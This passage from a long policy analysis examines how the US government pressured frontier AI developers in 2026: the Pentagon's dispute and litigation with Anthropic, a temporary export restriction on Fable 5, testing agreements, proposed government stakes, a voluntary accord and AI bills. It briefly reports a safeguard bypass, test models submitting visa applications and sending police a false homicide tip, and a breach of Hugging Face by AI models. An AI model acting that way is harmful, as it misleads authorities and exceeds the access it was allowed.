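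The project would also need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was manageable because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act to speed up orders and requisition power from existing plants. The government could realistically use the act to speed up orders, but the act no longer allows requisition, so officials would have to rely on allocation to get power from existing plants.

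Berg and Ho assumed spending of $244 billion a year, less than a third of what the five companies planned to spend in 2026, so extra public money would now accelerate AI much less than they estimated. The project would still gain from pooling computing power. They calculated that consolidation alone would give it four to five times as much as the largest single developer, roughly a year's worth of growth at the rate they assumed. That lead is longer than the usual gap between American developers, and the project could use it for safety work or to build more capable models sooner.

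They did not predict that a project would happen, and they listed reasons it might fall short. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. Very large training runs also depend on smaller experiments that developers have to run one after another, and more chips would not remove that delay.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails and where it holds

In 1942 the Army had to create an industry to build the atomic bomb. Most of the physicists worked at universities, the factories did not exist, and the government would be the only customer. In AI, private companies already employ the researchers, own or rent the chips, and serve the customers. Every chip the government reserved for its project would be taken from an existing business, a problem the Army did not have with plutonium.

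The bomb project also had a clear finish, because a test would show whether the bomb worked. AGI has no agreed test, so officials running a project to build it could keep racing whatever level of capability they reached. Levin and Maas point out that money speeds up research only once scientists have broken the problem into parts that many people can work on at the same time. A huge bomb program in 1932 would probably have failed, because the basic physics was not yet understood. In 2020, Levin and Maas were unsure whether AI research had reached that point. Companies' current spending suggests that their managers think it has.

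A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that bomb-making has a difficult step that governments can monitor, uranium enrichment, while electricity, aerospace and the internet had no such step. Large computing clusters could play that role for AI, since they are expensive and hard to hide. But a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need the cluster that trained it, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to make the enriched uranium or plutonium.

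The Manhattan Project is a better comparison for urgency. Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, and the Army tested a bomb 31 months later. The Army developed two fuels at once because nobody knew which would be ready first, and the project's top priority rating put its orders ahead of other war production. The project cost $2.2 billion over five years, while an early estimate for the first three years was $148 million. A government that believed China was about to build superintelligence would probably accept similar waste, and it might also be impatient with a six-week delay for alignment work.

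A government takeover of AI developers could also involve secrecy, though less complete than that of the atomic bomb project. Stine reports that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the bomb project, and that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank check without knowing what the project was. A modern government could hardly hide a merger of publicly traded companies. But it could classify their work afterwards, which would make it even harder for outsiders to tell whether a safety pause was real.

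Security is the most common argument for state involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. State control would probably make theft harder, but it did not stop espionage at the Manhattan Project. The Army guarded the project's sites and limited what each worker knew, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

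### Why these cases give no base rate

These cases cannot show how often the US government takes over an industry that becomes vital to national security, because they were included only if the government acted. A base rate would also need all the occasions when officials could have taken over and chose not to. Hanna calls his own history "illustrative".

In several cases, the US government has left struggling or strategically important companies in private hands. Roosevelt did not nationalize companies widely during the Great Depression. Lockheed, a major defense contractor, received loan guarantees in 1971 and stayed private. After September 11, the government lent to airlines and took options on their shares but, with one partial exception, did not interfere in their management. Private companies also came to dominate aerospace and the internet, even though both were enormously important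 to the military.

Even with a complete list, how common takeovers look would depend on what counts as one case. In Hanna's table of wartime seizures, one row covers about 3,300 coal mines and another covers a single aircraft factory. Counting companies would make takeovers look routine, but most would be coal mines and railroads seized over labor disputes, which have little to do with AI. Counting new technologies with military value would leave only a handful of examples, including radio and atomic energy among those taken over and aerospace and the internet among those that were not.

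## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the restriction of Fable 5

Two government actions involving Anthropic in 2026 are more direct evidence than the history of railroads and reactors. In February, the Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic did, while the Commerce Department wanted more.

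### Two limits that existed on paper

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, gives the fullest account of the Pentagon dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

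Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the military, which could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could remove that objection. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was never written to address. A promise to stay within the law doesn't answer that objection, so this limit was much harder to reconcile with what the Pentagon wanted.

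Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it had supplied a model for military systems, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Pentagon fought over the wording anyway, which suggests that officials cared about the principle or that they expected their own lawyers and contractors to honor the contract.

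### From a contract term to a blacklist

Pentagon officials first demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting it on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this general policy by instructing the department, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This left his negotiators little room to make an exception.

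Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael had been negotiating draft language by email since December. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei in person, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

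These threats are hard to reconcile because, as Lin later pointed out, the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. They make more sense as bargaining, since each would have hurt the company in a different way.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to do any business with the company. Both allowed the military up to six months to phase out Claude, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

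The government did not use the Defense Production Act (DPA), perhaps partly because of legal doubts about compelling a company to drop its terms. A blacklist is also easier to carry out, because it needs no cooperation from the company's engineers and officials have far more freedom over what they buy than over what a company must make.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. By then, Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun ending their use of Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered Claude's removal from all military systems within 180 days.

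The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. The risk of losing other customers was much more serious. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. His judgment deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI had just taken his customer. But Hegseth's memorandum required "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, and any protection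 OpenAI obtained would have had to be compatible with those terms.

The companies differ less than the dispute may suggest. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain, which show a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Some of the rivals' employees also did not share their employers' position. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

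The Pentagon found replacements fairly quickly. By September, it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the uses it objected to, but the military could still use competitors' models for them if those companies' terms allow it.

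### The government's case against Anthropic

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, which might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and of using the negotiations for publicity.

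Michael based the claim about an approval role on a December meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably take it to mean having to phone a company during a battle. Michael also cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. The executive took no action to stop it, and Amodei confirmed before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

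On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to access a deployed model. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's concern was that Anthropic might build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version without telling the Pentagon.

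That argument is more serious than the first. Nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model, so a military that depends on one has good reason to worry about the next version. But the same is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

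Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defended the Pentagon without relying on the sabotage argument. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical technology makes operations uncertain. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid an unrelated contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software, which Hegseth's announcement would have done.

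The argument about updates matters for safety planning beyond this case. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and much alignment work consists of deciding which ones. If a customer can treat this training as sabotage, a developer could be penalized for ordinary post-training that it never hid.

### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had made designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, it challenged the public announcements and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a power Congress created in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by an adversary. It also asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the second designation, made under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

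Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic filed. Netzwoche's *US-Gericht stoppt Einstufung von Anthropic als Sicherheitsrisiko* (2026) reported that she considered the designation unlawful and unfounded. The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's announcement, but the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means.

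Her final ruling of August 27 gave several grounds, any of which would have been a serious problem for the government:

- Retaliation. The First Amendment protected Anthropic's public criticism, and the government punished the company for it. The two limits had been in place for two years while officials gave Anthropic security clearance and praised its work. Nobody recorded any concern about the supply chain until the dispute became public.
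- Process. The government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before penalizing it, as the Fifth Amendment required.
- Statutory limits. Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and nothing in the law let Hegseth order contractors to stop unrelated business with it.
- Reasoning. The justifications kept changing, and the government went on seeking Anthropic's help. In April, for instance, senior White House officials discussed collaborating with Amodei on the Mythos model.

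Lin ruled for the government on one point, rejecting Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, largely because the company had not argued it well enough. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order preserved that freedom while permanently blocking the measures.

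The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the Pentagon. On April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted in Clearinghouse's case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

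The rulings can formally coexist because they concern different statutes, but they are in tension because both courts were judging essentially the same decision by the same official.

| Measure | Latest ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive that all federal agencies stop using Claude | Unlawful retaliation (San Francisco, August) | Agencies blocked from carrying it out |
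| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (San Francisco, August) | Blocked |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Unlawful (San Francisco, August) | Blocked |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, September) | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). This is far narrower than the general boycott Hegseth announced.

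On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence because they leave out the petitions the court turned down, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests.

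The government's appeal against the March injunction has been before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, since April. Both sides had agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government can now cite that ruling as a favorable precedent, although the Ninth Circuit does not have to follow it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the directive did not cover. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*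 (2026) describes this as the only way to be sure of complying.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the directive came from the Commerce Department. The department had withdrawn its general rule on exporting model weights a year earlier, so it acted against two named models from one company. It has used similar letters before, including one in 2022 that restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. The legal basis is less certain here because foreign customers who send questions to Fable 5 never receive its weights, and it is debatable whether such access counts as an export. Anthropic obeyed at once, without waiting for a court to decide.

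Chow reports that officials had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic had the same understanding, but said the government's letter contained no details. The company considered what it had seen of the method to be minor, and argued that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none had found a way to defeat them broadly.

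If the concern was only what Anthropic described, the response looks disproportionate. No developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such methods, so applying the same standard consistently would keep nearly every frontier model off the market. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small, and officials may have known something they couldn't put in a letter.

Talks in Washington the following Monday ended without agreement, according to a Wired report cited in *Anthropic Still at Odds With White House Over Claude Fable 5* (Mitchell, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls and that customers began to regain access on July 1. The restriction had lasted 19 days. The department never explained the restriction, according to *Anthropic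 Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the directive was a sincere safety measure or a continuation of the dispute that began in February. The timing is suspicious, but the government had spent the spring working with Anthropic on Mythos, which is some evidence against simple hostility. The lack of an explanation also prevents the developer from fixing whatever was wrong and other developers from learning what would keep their own models on the market.

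The ban on access by foreign employees could have done more harm to safety work than the loss of customers. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. If Anthropic applied the directive strictly, some of the people best able to repair the model's safeguards would have had no access to it.

### Which decisions were in dispute

Each case was openly about only one of the five decision rights.

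| Decision right | Pentagon dispute | Fable 5 restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Start or stop training | Not contested; Anthropic kept it | Not contested; Anthropic kept it |
| Hold the weights | Not contested; Anthropic kept them, and copies ran on military systems it could not reach | Not contested; Anthropic kept them |
| Set permitted uses | Contested; Anthropic kept its limits and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers | Not contested; Anthropic kept it |
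| Approve release | Not contested; Anthropic kept it | Contested; the Commerce Department held it for 19 days, then Anthropic resumed access |
| Inspect | Not contested; the Pentagon already tested each model before using it | Not contested; the government had helped test the safeguards before launch |

Anthropic defied the order to allow more uses. Complying would have meant dropping the two limits and giving up a position that it described as central to its purpose. It obeyed the order to stop, which the companies' safety frameworks leave room to do. Planners should probably expect other safety-minded companies to accept government restrictions fairly readily and to resist demands to supply AI.

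### How far the two cases generalize

The cases are good evidence that this administration will coerce a leading developer at short notice. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth and no warning in June. The government also first used its powers to exclude and forbid, which are easier to use than powers to compel. It stopped buying Claude, told others to stop, and restricted access to a product. It never made Anthropic build or hand over anything the company had refused to provide.

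These events are weaker evidence about other companies. Anthropic had publicly quarreled with the administration for months and earned enough to give up a $200 million contract. A developer that needed the money might have signed. Companies that give in privately also don't file lawsuits, so a record built from court documents makes open resistance look more common than it is.

The courts gave Anthropic substantial protection from punishment but very little influence over what the military buys. A lawsuit against a brief export order might also achieve nothing before the order ended. Lin took 17 days to act, which is fast for federal litigation but nearly as long as the whole restriction on Fable 5 lasted. A delay of a few weeks could still decide who releases a model first.

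Neither case shows what would happen if the government wanted control of a training run or of the weights. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude Gov, and the Commerce Department only needed Fable 5 to go offline. A court cannot reliably return weights once the government has them, so even a 17-day wait for an injunction could be too long.

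## Early access, government shares and bills in Congress

Anthropic's two clashes with the government were unusual, because for most of 2026 American officials gained influence over frontier developers without going to court. They asked to test models, discussed taking shares and collected signatures on a pledge, while members of Congress wrote bills that would turn some of these requests into law. A developer that gives up a power voluntarily has little to challenge in court later.

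### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements that gave the government access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

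By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This should help safety, because government weapons experts know things about real attacks that a company's staff may not.

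It also creates a new risk, because a model without safeguards is more dangerous than the public version if it is stolen or leaked. NIST does not specify whether CAISI receives a copy of the weights or tests the model on the developer's own servers. If CAISI receives a copy, the government already shares the second decision right, holding the weights. Otherwise, the agreements only allow the government to inspect the model with the developer's consent. CAISI can tell a company about a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

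### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 created a more formal route for early access. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
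- The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The test measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its developers would not be covered. A developer could also use a covered model internally for as long as it liked, because the 30 days count back from the first release to outsiders. That release is to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

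An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. A company that waited that long while its American rivals did not could lose its whole lead over them. With a 30-day wait, it would lose perhaps a third of that lead, and its safety staff could use the time to run their own tests.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration's actions starkly contradict the order. They were certainly contrary to its spirit, but the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and the department relied on export controls. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not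 have sued over the broken assurance anyway.

OpenAI restricted its next release because the government asked it to, without an order. On June 26, the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, describes these partners as vetted by the federal government, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

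The Center for American Progress argues that the Fable 5 restriction was an implicit threat that made OpenAI's cooperation voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank that openly distrusts the president, and it can't show what OpenAI would have done otherwise. But Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", so he clearly had not wanted it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues had warned clients of milder pressure. They found no penalty for staying out of the scheme, but thought companies that did so might lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners.

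Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The article cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few outside bodies that test frontier models before release.

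Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The officials who check a model for dangers may therefore work alongside colleagues impatient to use it.

### What a government share would buy

Trump is interested in public stakes in AI companies, Senator Sanders has proposed a tax of half the largest AI companies' stock, and OpenAI has suggested giving the government 5% of itself. Each of these would make the government a part-owner of frontier developers. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding by late September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth about $70 billion.

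As of early December, none of these proposals appears to have given the government shares in a frontier developer. Congress has not passed Sanders's tax, and neither OpenAI nor the White House seems to have announced a deal. Officials could hardly turn promised grants into shares, as they did with Intel, because the leading AI developers raise their money privately. The government would have to buy shares with new money, receive them as a gift or collect them through a tax.

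The control a government gets from a stake would depend mostly on the stake's votes. A shareholder with 5% of the votes rarely decides an election of directors, but one with 50% nearly always would, because some of the other shareholders never vote. At some companies, founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta have ten votes each, so he would probably still outvote a government that held half the company in ordinary stock. Non-voting shares give their holder a portion of any dividends and of the price if someone buys the company, but no say in how managers run it.

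Non-voting shares deal with the problem of control but leave a conflict of interest, because the government may have to delay a model that isn't safe enough even though it would gain as a shareholder from the model's sale. If it held $70 billion of OpenAI's shares and they fell by 5% after it delayed a launch, it would lose $3.5 billion on paper. It might also make money by restricting a competitor's model. This would matter even if officials weren't corrupt, because every close decision would affect the value of the government's shares.

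The government already has some interest in these companies' success because it taxes their profits. But a tax applies to every company, whereas a stake in OpenAI would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic. Sanders's version would reduce that favoritism by taking half of each of the largest companies, but it would also give the Treasury an enormous interest in the growth of the whole industry. That interest is in tension with his other proposal, a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of public ownership can reply that a government also bears much of the losses from a disaster, while private shareholders mostly do not. They have a point, but the gains from a launch would appear within days, and a disaster might happen under a different president.

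Keeping the shares and the safety decisions in separate agencies would help somewhat, but both agencies would still answer to the same president. Officials can also have private interests. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility of a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

### The accord and the reporting duty

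On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism, and notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

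The accord gave no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up to handle AI, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These dates also make the four layers clearer:

- An internal team to monitor model safety, by December 31.
- An external auditor, hired by December 31.
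- Technical safety controls, with a roadmap by December 31 and minimum internal standards by January 31.
- An independent board committee to review compliance, which each company will "aim" to convene by January 31.

All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own standards, so it could meet every deadline with a friendly auditor and easy standards. The accord still helps safety a little, because an auditor who finds something alarming creates a record that a board, a court or a future regulator could request. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the task force, polices deceptive business practices, so it might also be able to pursue a company that lied to the public about keeping its promises.

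The task force has taken a harsher tone about incidents. On October 9 it told all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that a disclosure by Anthropic prompted the demand. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, and a model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over AI companies. The task force named no penalty and no law that would support one.

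Emil Michael will build the reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is the Pentagon official who had argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. Reports from every developer could give the government early warning and reveal patterns that no single company would see. But a company may hesitate to send an embarrassing report to an official who has tried to blacklist one of its competitors. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by promising lenient treatment to people who report their own mistakes. In its October statement, the task force instead warned that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs.

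### The bills

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) highlights three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stricter state laws.

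The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the largest gap in the June order. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow, to limit inputs such as computing power, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for harm to third parties from unintended model behavior.

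The draft's weakness is its slow schedule. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well into the period when Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval, based on testing by independent organizations, before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also uses outside verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, a new under secretary would license the verifiers, receive incident reports and have 180 days to write the main rules, according to a summary from her office. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, which would make today's voluntary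 documents enforceable.

Other bills would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a bipartisan group proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security this power over systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September, but senators said that neither it nor the other AI safety bills then before the Senate were advancing, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

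The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason, argued that existing models already have those traits. If so, the bill would immediately transfer the right to stop training from developers to the government.

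Senator Blackburn's draft is the only one of these proposals known to mention a takeover by name, in the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". A clause that gave an official the power to seize a company, specified the compensation and provided the money would be much stronger evidence of a coming takeover than that phrase is.

The main powers in the three leading bills are to stop, slow or inspect. A company with a cautious safety plan could accept almost all of them, and some would help it by making its competitors wait too. But the bills would not protect the company from an order to remove a safeguard or supply a model for a use it had ruled out. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to accept that presidents may need to restrict a model temporarily, but to require disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those protections would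 have helped Anthropic in June, when nobody would explain the restriction.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The December bills are therefore mostly early proposals for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

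### Escalation or oscillation

| Measure | Decision right affected | Force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Inspect | Voluntary | In use |
| June executive order | Inspect; a say in early release | Voluntary on paper | Framework finished but secret |
| OpenAI's 5% proposal | None without votes or special terms | By agreement | No known deal |
| Sanders's stock tax | Potentially all five, if the shares have votes | Law | Not passed |
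| September accord | None; companies oversee themselves | Voluntary | Deadlines in December and January |
| October reporting demand | Inspect, through incident reports | "Not optional", with no stated penalty | Reporting system planned |
| SAFE AI Act | Start or stop training, approve release, inspect | Law | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approve release, inspect | Law | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Approve release, inspect | Law | Revised version proposed |
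| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Start or stop training | Law | Introduced |

Inspection expanded fairly steadily over the year. The government had testing agreements in May and a formal route to early access in June. It demanded incident reports in October and had dates for outside audits in December. Officials withdrew none of these measures, although the audits give the government no direct access.

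The administration alternately tightened and loosened its control over model releases. Trump called off one signing in May and disclaimed licensing in June, but later that month his administration restricted Fable 5 and limited GPT-5.6. It had relaxed both restrictions by July 8, and in September the president praised the companies for policing themselves. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October. Yet Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Developers were apparently still expected to consult the government before a major launch, even though the restrictions on particular models had ended.

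The companies kept the right to start or stop training throughout. Only the bills would change that, and Congress has not passed any of them.

Much of the tightening followed alarming events. Mythos prompted the June order, the Hugging Face breach prompted a kill switch bill, and the visa applications prompted the reporting demand. The government seems to be reacting to incidents rather than following a plan for state control or changing policy at random. If this continues, its role will grow about as fast as the incidents do, and officials will return to praising industry between them. However, one year under one unpredictable president is a small sample, and his successor could quickly drop nearly all of the year's measures because they depend on executive discretion.

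The practical danger for developers is treating a quiet period as settled policy. In June, the order that took Fable 5 off the market came less than two weeks after the promise not to create a license. A release plan that depends on a fixed launch date could easily fail under those conditions. Developers could have handled everything the government did to GPT-5.6 with a plan that allowed them to keep a model with a small group of partners for a few extra weeks.

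The task force's 120-day deadline to settle how the government should handle AI falls around February 12, 2027. A published rule on which models need approval, backed by a named law and a penalty, would be strong evidence of escalation. Another set of voluntary deadlines would suggest that the administration prefers not to commit itself before the next incident.

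## How China directs its AI developers

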